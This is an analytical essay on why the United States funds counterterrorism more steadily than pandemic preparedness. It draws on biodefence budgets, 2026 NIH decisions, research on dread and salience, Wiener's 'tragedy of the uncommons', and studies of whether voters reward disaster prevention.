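Disease gives the best comparison because an outbreak can begin with or without an enemy, and many of the defences are the same. In the United States, biodefence, which is work against deliberately released pathogens, expanded greatly after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people. Burns and Slovic describe how people all over the country called hotlines, took suspicious post to the police and asked for antibiotics. Investigators took some time to establish that international terrorists had not sent the letters. The "massive efforts" that followed included research, disaster planning and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. However, the letters came only weeks after 11 September, and the response might have been much smaller in a calmer year.

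Less than two years later, SARS killed more than 150 times as many people as the anthrax letters but did not lead to a programme of that size. However, the anthrax deaths were in the United States and the SARS deaths were abroad, so the difference in response may be due as much to distance as to the lack of a human enemy.

US budgets suggest that threats with a human adversary attract more funding. By the Stimson Center's count, the US health department spent $71 billion on homeland security from 2002 to 2017, more than six times the combined emergency packages for pandemic influenza and Ebola. This comparison overstates the effect of an adversary, because the $71 billion paid for hospital readiness and emergency planning that would help in any outbreak, the two totals may overlap, and regular health budgets also paid for work on natural disease.

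Much of the money prepares for both deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on emerging diseases and biodefence together. The July 2026 estimate of what federal agencies need for emergency medicines was $66.9 billion, of which at most about $23 billion was for products aimed at a single threat such as anthrax, nerve agents or radiation. Disease surveillance and new ways of making vaccines help however an outbreak starts, but a stock of anthrax vaccine doesn't protect anyone from influenza.

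Fear of an enemy can therefore lead governments to fund pandemic preparedness, but it can also hinder that work. States, for example, could not spend their first bioterrorism money on pandemic planning. Federal support for state and local health preparedness later shrank, while the TSA kept its screeners. Both programmes began as answers to terrorism, so the difference must have come from something else, such as which agency held the money or how visible the work was. Congress also funded influenza vaccines and drugs in 2005 without any enemy to fear.

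### The National Institutes of Health in 2026

Two decisions in 2026 give more recent evidence on whether having a human adversary protects a programme's budget. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, a Nature investigation published on 13 February 2026, reports the earlier one, an instruction to NIAID staff to delete both that phrase and "biodefense" from the institute's web pages. Four employees expected NIAID to give both subjects lower priority when it reviewed its grants. Two weeks earlier, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had described a "complete transformation" of NIAID away from HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness and towards immunology and the infections that Americans have now.

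Officials dropped biodefence along with pandemic preparedness, which suggests that having an enemy doesn't reliably protect a budget. Their reasons had little to do with terrorism. Bhattacharya and colleagues argued that NIAID's research had neither prevented the pandemic nor spared Americans some of the highest excess mortality in the developed world, and many Republicans blamed the institute's former director, Anthony Fauci, for lockdowns and school closures. Biodefence seems to have suffered because it shared an institute with pandemic research. However, the order to change the website doesn't show how much money, if any, either subject lost.

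Officials also idled the White House's pandemic office in June 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. NIH put COVID-19 on a list of research it no longer supports, and Scientific American quotes the health department's explanation that "the COVID-19 pandemic is over". An official can declare an outbreak over, but it is harder to say that nobody is planning another attack, and this may be the most important advantage counterterrorism gets from having an enemy. Viruses that could cause the next pandemic still circulate in animals, but they do not remind voters of the danger as a surviving terrorist group does.

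The later decision went the other way. On 3 September 2026 Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, revealed an agreement under which NIH could send research money to the Department of Defense. In *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026), she warned that the department could gain access to billions of dollars meant for research on diseases such as influenza, malaria and HIV. She linked the plan to the cost of the war with Iran.

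Accounts differ on whether officials had finalised the deal. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* cites a report in Nature that they had not, but according to Academy (2026), a policy briefing for medical researchers, they signed it in early August and it runs until 2036. The department published the text on 4 September.

The Department of War and NIH's *Interagency Agreement* covers pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. NIH would pay, and the military office responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence would award contracts for drugs, tests and protective equipment. NIH has the final say on products for civilians, and the military office has the final say on products for troops. NIH could also pay for extra staff at the military office.

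Bhattacharya said that NIAID would lead the work and that all of it would serve public health. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, called it a joint effort against biological pathogens. Donovan, who works for an advocacy group, objects in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (2026) that the agreement sets no limit on the transfers. Donovan notes that the military office receives less than $2 billion a year and NIH about $50 billion, and calculates that almost half a trillion dollars could move over ten years, which would require NIH to hand over nearly its whole budget. No money moves until NIH places a separate order, and either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice.

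The agreement is some evidence that pandemic preparedness is less likely to be cut when it is tied to defense against an enemy. In February officials were turning NIAID away from pandemic research, and by August they had agreed to fund work on pandemic influenza through an office that also defends against biological weapons. But DeLauro's explanation, that a department short of money went looking for more, also fits these facts. The orders will be better evidence. If they are mainly for drugs and tests that work against new viruses, the military connection will have helped preserve pandemic preparedness. It will have taken money away from preparedness if they are mainly for antitoxins and equipment for soldiers.

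## Dread and salience

People can fear threats that have no enemy behind them, such as nuclear waste. Psychologists attribute much of this fear to dread, the sense that a danger is catastrophic and beyond one's control. Other researchers put more weight on salience, or how readily a threat comes to mind. Dread explains little of the difference between terrorism and pandemics, because people also dread deadly new diseases. Salience explains more of the difference before COVID-19, but it does not explain why Congress still did not pay for lasting preparedness after the disease had killed over a million Americans.

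### How psychologists measure dread

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced the usual method, the psychometric paradigm, in 1978. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and vaccination, on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills many people at once and how well science understands it. Later studies used up to 90 hazards and 18 scales.

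Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that people call uncontrollable, for instance, are usually ones they also call catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses such patterns to replace many scales with a few combined scores:

Score of a hazard = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is the hazard's average rating on one scale, measured in standard deviations from the average of all the hazards, and each w is the weight given to that scale. The analysis sets the weights so that a few scores reproduce as much of the variation in the original ratings as possible. Two scores, dread and unfamiliarity, account for most of that variation. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that seem new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both, while X-rays scored much lower on dread. The public's judgements of a hazard's risk closely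 followed its dread score.

*A Multi-Method, Multi-Hazard Approach to Explore the Uniqueness of Terrorism Risk Perceptions* (Lee, Lemyre and Krewski, 2010) points out that the method shows which hazards people worry about more than others, but not how a person comes to worry about any of them. The dread score also mixes the feeling of dread with beliefs, such as whether anyone can control the danger. Saying that people fear terrorism because they dread it is therefore close to circular. The useful claim is that beliefs about control, choice and catastrophe cause the fear.

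Lee and colleagues' own results give that claim little support. In early 2004, a telephone survey asked 1,503 Canadians about terrorism, motor vehicles, climate change, mobile phones and recreational exercise. Respondents saw terrorism as more uncertain and less under their control than the other hazards, but also as less of a threat to their health. People who felt they had more control over terrorism worried about it more, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps worried people take precautions and then feel more in control. The response rate was only 12.7 percent, and someone who feels personally safe may still want the government to protect others. Even so, the results suggest that people can see a threat as uncertain and beyond their control without being very alarmed by it.

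### Dread of attacks and dread of disease

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) follows the usual practice of classing terrorism as a high-dread risk, along with plane crashes and nuclear accidents. The original psychometric studies covered activities and technologies, so they give no score for a pandemic. But a new and deadly infection has all the qualities that define dread. Nobody chooses exposure, individuals can do little to stop it, and it can kill on a huge scale. Ordinary influenza is different because people catch it every winter and nearly always recover.

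Americans' reaction to Ebola in 2014 shows how frightening a disease can be. After doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States, Twitter posts mentioning Ebola rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute, and many soon included false claims that it spread through air, water or food. Ebola killed two people in the United States that year, yet in a Gallup poll that November, 17 percent of Americans named it the country's most urgent health problem, more than named cancer.

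Jagiello and Hills tested whether dread also makes alarming information spread more easily. The first person in each of 14 chains read a balanced set of articles about either nuclear energy, which people dread, or food additives, which they generally don't. That person wrote a message for the next person, who wrote another, and so on. Negative statements made up 74 percent of the messages about nuclear energy and 65 percent of those about food additives. When the sixth person in a chain also received the original articles, the messages about nuclear energy did not return to their original balance.

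The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain and those about food additives did not, but the difference between the two trends was not significant. Reading the messages also did not raise people's sense of risk more for nuclear energy than for additives. At most, the experiment suggests that talk about dreaded subjects is more negative, which would apply to pandemics as much as to terrorism.

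As in the theme-park survey, the number of deaths seems to matter little. Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, studied 108 accidents and reports of danger, nearly all from North America between 1976 and 1987. Students at the University of Oregon read a brief news item about each and rated how they would respond. Three scientists rated the physical harm, and a panel of twelve experts rated the political and economic effects. The number of casualties had little correlation with the students' perceptions or intended responses. Students reacted more strongly when they thought managers had been incompetent or when an event seemed to signal further danger. They were far more inclined to act over a pesticide in food than over a fatal car crash.

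None of the 108 events killed people on the scale of a pandemic, so the result may not hold for the largest disasters. But it suggests why a government might respond more to an attack that killed 3,000 than to a disease that killed many more. The attack seemed to signal more harm to come, while the end of a wave of infection may seem to signal that the danger is passing.

People can also set much of their dread aside when they have time and information. RAND (2010), a research institute that advises the US government, describes a method in which participants study information on ten hazards, including an anthrax attack, a terrorist nuclear explosion, hurricanes and pandemic influenza, and then compare them. Participants in one set of sessions ranked pandemic influenza first and a nuclear attack fifth, behind three other natural disasters. They were not a representative sample, but their ranking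 was close to a ranking by expected losses and far from the United States' spending priorities.

### Sunstein's comparison with climate change

The best-known test of dread against other explanations concerns another neglected threat, climate change. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, considered four explanations for why the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism but done very little about climate change. The Iraq war alone cost the country more than the expected cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

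The psychometric account attributes the difference to dread. Sunstein objects that climate change is also involuntary, potentially catastrophic and beyond any individual's control, so dread predicts similar concern about climate change and terrorism. Americans were much more concerned about terrorism.

On the cultural account, people's values determine which dangers they take seriously. Someone who dislikes regulation may doubt that the climate is changing, because accepting it would justify controls on industry. This helps explain why Americans disagree about climate change, but not why alarm about terrorism spread through almost the whole population within days in 2001, since people's values cannot have changed so quickly.

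On the rational choice account, Americans weighed the costs and benefits. Cutting emissions would impose immediate costs on them, while many of the benefits would go to foreigners and future generations. Sunstein accepts that people reason in roughly this way. Americans believed that strong measures against terrorism would soon bring them large benefits at an acceptable cost, and that strong measures on climate change would not. But this does not explain where those beliefs came from.

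Sunstein prefers a behavioural account, in which people with limited time and knowledge use mental shortcuts to judge risks. The main shortcut is judging a danger by how easily examples of it come to mind. After September 2001 any American could picture a terrorist attack, but few could picture a disaster that they blamed on climate change. Probability neglect, outrage and short-sightedness add to the difference in how people respond to the two risks. Sunstein concluded that Americans would support significant action on the climate only if it seemed inexpensive or if new information, perhaps including a striking event, showed that they had much to gain in the near future.

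The objection to dread as an explanation also applies to pandemics, and is probably stronger there. A defender of the psychometric account could say that people don't really dread climate change because it does its harm gradually and through many causes. That is harder to say of a disease that fills hospitals with people who can't breathe. The defender could reply that officials and voters before 2020 thought of pandemics as bad influenza seasons. But the bird flu that alarmed senior officials in 2005 was far deadlier than ordinary influenza, and interest in preparing for it still faded.

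The rational choice account has more trouble explaining underpreparation for pandemics than inaction on climate change. Americans would receive much of the benefit of American preparedness and might need it within a few years, and the cost is small compared with the expected loss. Cultural division was not an obstacle before 2020, when few voters had strong views on vaccine stockpiles. Of the four accounts, the behavioural one has the fewest problems explaining the period before COVID-19.

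### Availability and focusing events

Psychologists call the shortcut at the centre of Sunstein's account the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1973, asked people whether K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. K was more common as the third letter, but most people chose the first because words such as "kitchen" come to mind more easily than words such as "ask". The shortcut often works well because common things are usually easy to remember, but it misleads people when something uncommon is memorable for another reason.

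Political scientists use a related idea, the focusing event, to explain when governments act. A focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It lets people who already have a proposal present it as the answer to a problem that everyone can see. Timothy Ray, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, made a similar point when he said that "things don't change significantly without a crisis", as quoted in April 2020 by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. His examples were the Second World War, Pearl Harbor, the Cuban missile crisis and 11 September.

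The attacks of 2001 fit the definition almost perfectly. In Gallup polls earlier that year, less than half of one percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, but in October 46 percent did. Terrorism was just as involuntary and uncontrollable in August as in October, and Americans had already seen bombings at the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995, where 168 people died, so the change in concern must have come from the attacks themselves.

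Officials' attention changed too. *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that the government had drawn up fifteen standard disasters for emergency planners to prepare for. Twelve were terrorist attacks, according to *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Planners had therefore imagined a pandemic, but they made it just one of the fifteen disasters, although the country had been through three influenza pandemics in the previous century and only one attack on the scale of 11 September.

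A comparison of two neighbouring countries helps to separate salience from dread. In July 2003, soon after an outbreak of SARS in Toronto, Feigenson, Bailis and Klein (2004) surveyed American and Canadian students for *Perceptions of Terrorism and Disease Risks*. Lee and colleagues report that the Canadians rated their own risk of death or serious illness as lower from terrorism and higher from SARS than the Americans rated theirs. Each threat was in itself equally dreadful in both countries, but the students had different recent events in mind. The risks also differed somewhat, so their answers may have been partly accurate. Swedish surveys show a similar effect over time. Swedes saw terrorism as a serious threat shortly after the attacks of 2001, but nine months later they rated it low compared with other hazards.

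### How quickly concern fades

At first, COVID-19 held Americans' attention about as much as the September 11 attacks had. In April 2020, 45 percent told Gallup that it was the country's most important problem, almost the same share that had named terrorism in October 2001. In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2020, 79 percent called infectious disease a major threat to the United States and 73 percent said the same of terrorism, the first time that disease had ranked higher.

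Concern about both threats then faded, but in different ways. Terrorism soon stopped being the problem people named first, and by early November 2015 only 3 percent named it. The figure jumped to 16 percent in December after attacks in Paris and in San Bernardino, California, then fell again. The share of Americans who strongly supported doing whatever was needed to stop terrorism, even if it intruded on people's rights, also fell, from almost half in 2001 to 30 percent by 2003, according to Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009).

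When pollsters mention terrorism by name, however, most Americans still say the government should give it high priority. In Pew's annual survey, 83 percent called defending the country against terrorism a top priority in January 2002, and 60 percent still did in 2023. The share who called dealing with COVID-19 a top priority fell from 78 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023.

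That last question was about one outbreak, which was ending, so it exaggerates the contrast. Pew's foreign policy surveys allow a fairer comparison because they cover infectious diseases in general.

| Question | Survey | Terrorism | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a major threat to the United States? | March 2020 | 73% | 79% |
| Should it be a top foreign policy priority? | February 2021 | 71% | 71% |
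| Should it be a top foreign policy priority? | April 2024 | 73% | 52% |

Three years after the two threats tied, terrorism led by 21 points, although COVID-19 had killed far more Americans in that time than terrorists had in the country's entire history. People have come to expect the government to work on terrorism even when they aren't thinking about it. Disease came close to that status in 2021 but then fell back. Salience, in the sense of what comes to mind first, can't explain the gap, since by 2024 hardly anyone named either threat as the country's main problem.

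### SARS and MERS as tests

If a vivid event leads governments to prepare, countries that suffered a frightening outbreak before 2020 should have been readier for COVID-19. Taiwan and South Korea were. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government set up a national command centre for epidemics the following year. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan.

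MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the public blamed the government for acting slowly and for concealing which hospitals had cases. The government then changed the law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than thirty confirmed cases. By the end of the year, about 900 South Koreans had died of the disease, or 18 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States.

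SARS and MERS are good examples for the salience account because the outbreaks were small. They made another pandemic easy to imagine without making one more likely, and they showed officials exactly which parts of the system had failed. Both governments kept up their preparations for years without another large outbreak, unlike the United States after bird flu or Ebola.

Remembering an outbreak was neither enough to keep a country prepared nor necessary for it to do well against COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, more than in any other country outside Asia, and the government responded by creating a national public health agency. But in 2019 Canada threw away about two million expired masks from a federal warehouse without replacing them, and the auditor general later found that the country's early warning system had issued no alert about the outbreak in Wuhan. COVID-19 killed about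 400 people per million in Canada in 2020. New Zealand had no deaths from SARS and lost only 25 people to COVID-19 that year.

Taiwan and South Korea also had other reasons to be alert. Both are close to China, and Taiwan's government distrusted Chinese official statements and was shut out of the World Health Organization. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, which made their borders easier to close. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the result came from memory rather than geography or politics.

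Vivid memories can also make preparation too narrow. Taiwan was ready to keep a virus out, as it had needed to do with SARS, but was slow to obtain vaccines. When an outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1 percent of the population had received a dose, and more than 800 people died over the next few months. The United States also prepared too narrowly after 2001, when it devoted so much effort to stopping another hijacking.

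### Why COVID-19 did not have the same effect

COVID-19 should have been the most effective focusing event. After 2020, pandemics seemed to meet both of Sunstein's conditions for action on climate change, because preparedness was cheap compared with the loss and Americans had just learned how much they had to gain from it. In April 2020 Kori Schake, director of defence studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected needs such as health care to put "enormous downward pressure on defense spending", the Center for Public Integrity reported. By 2024 the defence budget had risen from $740 billion to about $886 billion, roughly in line with inflation. Congress turned down most of the money proposed for pandemics, and the government later cut emergency grants and vaccine contracts.

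One possible answer is that people were exhausted after years of closures, masks and bad news, and wanted to think about something else. This plausibly explains why voters stopped caring, and helps to explain why they turned against officials who might impose new restrictions. But the public does not have to do anything to keep a factory on standby or track animal viruses, and exhaustion should have made people keener on measures that would spare them another lockdown. Exhaustion may have had more effect through the budget, since Congress had already approved enormous sums in relief and many members were tired of requests for COVID funding.

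Partisan division better explains part of what happened. In March 2020 Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points on whether infectious disease was a major threat, a smaller gap than on terrorism. By July, 85 percent of Democrats but only 46 percent of Republicans told Pew that the coronavirus was a major threat to public health. Americans soon associated pandemic policy with mandates and school closures, and politicians could gain support by opposing it. The attacks of 2001 at first united the parties, and the new department and the airport screeners were already in place by the time the parties began to quarrel over Iraq and surveillance.

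Partisan division cannot be the whole explanation, because Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022 but did not pass the Biden administration's preparedness plan. Funding had also dwindled after bird flu and Ebola, when the parties disagreed much less. Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, described an older problem in 2020, saying that in Congress "a vote for a defense dollar is a patriotic act", while a vote for public health had not been.

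The belief that the danger had passed probably mattered most. By 2023 nearly every American had some immunity from vaccination or infection, deaths had fallen sharply, and the government had declared the emergency over. This was good news about COVID-19, but people mistakenly treated it as good news about pandemics in general. Immunity to one virus gives little protection from the next, and the annual chance of another pandemic had not fallen. In Burns and colleagues' terms, the end of the outbreak signalled less future danger than there was.

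People rarely make that mistake about terrorism for long, because small attacks and failed plots keep reminding them of the threat. A simple model shows how much the timing of reminders could matter. Suppose that public concern halves every year after an event, and that a prevention programme keeps its funding only while concern stays above 5 points. If an attack each year adds 10 points, concern eventually swings between 20 just after each attack and 10 just before the next, so the programme never loses its funding. If a pandemic once every forty years adds 400 points, as much as all forty attacks together, concern falls below 5 after a little more than six years, and the programme goes unfunded for the remaining thirty-three.

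The numbers are invented, and smaller outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola also remind people of the threat. But most of these outbreaks killed few or no Americans, and officials could present each as a success or as somebody else's problem. The model also assumes that a programme ends as soon as the public loses interest, which is not true of agencies with secure budgets and loyal defenders. Still, it shows how a government that follows public concern could spend steadily on many small events and only briefly on one enormous one, even if the enormous one caused just as much concern in total.

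### The tragedy of the uncommons

Some disasters are so rare that nobody alive remembers one. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, argues that the misjudgement and mismanagement of these rare catastrophes is a distinct problem from the tragedy of the commons. In the tragedy of the commons, many people each gain by overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this, because they see the stocks shrink and can agree on limits. With rare catastrophes, they have little or no experience to learn from. Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect.

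The mental shortcut that raised concern about terrorism is also one reason people underrate pandemics. If people judge a danger by the examples they can recall, they will underrate it when they can recall none. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but by the early 2000s few people could remember it, and the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had left little trace in public memory.

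Another is numbing to large numbers. People feel strongly about one death, but their concern does not double when the number of deaths doubles. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, and compare two threats:

| Threat | Annual chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Chance × square root of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50% | 100 | 50 | 5 |
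| Epidemic | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

The epidemic is expected to kill twenty times as many people, yet it causes less concern. Numbing reverses the order of concern only when the larger disaster is much less likely, as is the case with tail risk. If both disasters were certain, 100,000 deaths would still cause more concern than 100.

Wiener's remaining reason is weak deterrence. The law discourages ordinary carelessness by making those responsible pay for the harm, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Imagine a laboratory company worth $10 billion that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the world is $1 billion a year. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on removing the danger, even though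 this would spare the world $1 billion a year in expected harm. A disaster large enough to destroy the courts would weaken deterrence further. This reason applies to accidents and to officials who fear punishment for failure, but not to natural outbreaks, such as when a virus passes from a bat to a farmer.

In a lecture on the same subject, summarised by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, Wiener adds that the public is often more worried than experts about dangers that people have experienced and remember, such as terrorism after 2001. Experts tend to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. The history of pandemic planning fits this pattern well, since officials and scientists warned repeatedly in writing before 2020 and voters showed little interest.

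Nuclear terrorism fits this pattern less well. It has never happened, so people have no example to recall, yet it frightened both the public and Vice President Cheney. The attacks of 11 September probably served as the example, since people could easily picture the same enemy with a worse weapon. If so, a rare catastrophe can become salient because of a smaller event that resembles it. SARS seems to have made pandemics salient in Taiwan, but not in the United States, where it killed nobody.

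COVID-19 is a more serious problem for this explanation of why states neglect pandemics. Unavailability can explain weak preparation before 2020, but every adult now remembers a pandemic. Wiener's argument would still apply to a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, because people may take the disaster they remember as the worst that can happen. No one alive remembers a virus that spread as easily as COVID-19 and killed a tenth of those it infected.

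Wiener argues for precaution against such events because governments can't learn from experience with them, not because the events are uncertain. A government uncertain about a common danger can start with modest measures, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. It can't do that with a disaster it could not survive or tolerate even once. Wiener also repeats the warning that precautions can create new risks, as the Iraq war did. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might help scientists make vaccines before an outbreak, but a laboratory accident could start one.

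## Attributability: who is blamed and who gets credit

Politicians could fund pandemic preparedness even after the public loses interest, if they expected voters to thank them for it later or blame them for neglecting it. Those expectations depend on what voters can trace back to politicians. Terrorism and pandemics differ in how easily voters can trace to a government the harms it failed to prevent, the harms it averted, and the precautions that proved needless.

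| What voters might trace to a government | Terrorism | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| A harm | Sudden and in one place, so people soon ask who missed the warnings, though the attackers take much of the blame | Deaths occur over months, and many officials, past and present, share responsibility |
| A harm averted | Arrests and trials reveal foiled plots, but a deterred attack leaves no trace | An outbreak that officials contain early looks much like one that was never dangerous |
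| A needless precaution | Hard to prove, because the precaution may have deterred an attack | Easy to see once a virus proves mild and doses go unused |

In August 2006, British police arrested a group that planned to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, and the public learned from the trials who the plotters were and how they had planned the attack. By contrast, when the SARS outbreak ended in 2003, health officials could not point to anyone who would have died without quarantine.

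### Votes after floods and storms

The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which included payments for lost crops and aid to flooded towns, from preparedness, which included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

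They then estimated an equation of this form:

Vote share of the president's party = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × its previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Damage, relief and preparedness are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as a habit of voting Republican, and the year effect removes national shifts in the vote. The remaining variation shows whether a county's vote changed when its spending did.

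Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness spending reduced damage. Counties where it had been 1 percent higher over the previous two election cycles suffered 0.105 percent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1 percent increase in spending saved about $49.4 million. That increase cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved about $15 in total, counting later cycles and assuming a 4 percent interest rate and 6 percent annual wear on the defences.

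The standard error of the damage estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 figure. That figure is also an average over all the projects, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project would probably save less, since governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. The return on levees is also limited evidence about the return on vaccines. But even at $3, preparedness would be a good investment, and it earned presidents no votes.

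Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the delay before a levee proves useful does not seem to explain why they didn't reward this spending. They gave no more credit for very large projects, and they did not respond only to spending in the last year before an election. Votes depended instead on who received the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost a crop, but not when it paid a town to clear debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded it if it had.

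The same figures show how counterterrorism affected other kinds of preparedness. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Grants to fire departments, most of them connected with terrorism, raised the total to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra recognise that governments' heavy investment in preventing another hijacking does not fit their pattern. They suggest that voters reward airport security because it is visible.

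### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that Americans value preparedness more than their votes imply. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who got no information about preparedness, the median respondent gave it 48 percent. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

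People who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others, whether exposure was measured by their own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. Information about the benefits of preparedness had more effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $50 million on average, compared with $44 million among those who read no such information. People who live through a disaster may learn that the risk is real without learning that preparation reduces the damage.

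Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. If so, politicians neglect preparedness partly because they misjudge their voters.

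*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) presents the most direct challenge. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and most in both groups even said the government should have spent more before COVID-19 to prepare for such a pandemic. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

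Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Spending more on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Short has since told officials who expect voters not to reward prevention spending that "you are wrong", according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

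That is too strong, because nearly all of this evidence measures opinions, while Healy and Malhotra measured votes. Both findings can be right. In the survey, people learned exactly what each governor had done, but real voters seldom know which politician paid for a flood wall, or that anyone did. Gilens and colleagues themselves suggest this as a reason prevention wins few votes in practice.

Their only evidence from real votes supports the same conclusion. Voters approved 82 percent of the eleven disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75 percent of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Voters in a referendum decide on the measure itself, so they don't have to work out whom to credit for it.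 However, some of these votes followed a disaster, and California's came a year after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood walls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern.

Politicians therefore have little electoral reason to prepare unless they can show voters their work, even though voters would like them to prepare. This explains the neglect of pandemics better than the spending on terrorism, because preventing an attack should earn politicians just as little credit.

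### Why governments buy defences that voters can see

Some defences against terrorism are visible even when no attack comes. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show how this could distort spending. The government in the model can buy visible defences against particular kinds of attack, such as airport screening. It can also pay for general work that voters can't see, such as infiltrating terrorist groups, or use the money for its own purposes, such as favours for its allies. Terrorists can switch to a tactic that the government has not defended against. Voters decide whether to re-elect the government, but can reward only the security work they can see.

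Suppose a government has $100 million for security, and terrorists attempt one attack a year. Without defences, the expected harm from an attack is $600 million on an airliner, $500 million on a train or $400 million at a stadium. Guarding airliners costs $50 million, as does guarding trains, and terrorists will avoid whichever is guarded. Spending $50 million on intelligence stops half of all plots, whatever their target, but spending $100 million stops only 55 percent.

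| How the government uses the $100 million | Target the terrorists choose | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Favours for allies | Airliner | $600 million |
| Guards for airliners, and favours | Train | $500 million |
| Guards for airliners and trains | Stadium | $400 million |
| Intelligence only | Airliner | $270 million |
| Guards for airliners, and intelligence | Train | $250 million |

Voters would be safest if the government guarded airliners and spent $50 million on intelligence work. But if they re-elected any government that promised this, it could guard the airliners, spend the rest of the money on favours and claim that its intelligence work was secret. The expected harm would then be $500 million. Voters can reduce this to $400 million by insisting on guards for trains as well. The government complies, and the country ends up with too many guards and no intelligence work, even though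 nobody has misjudged the risk.

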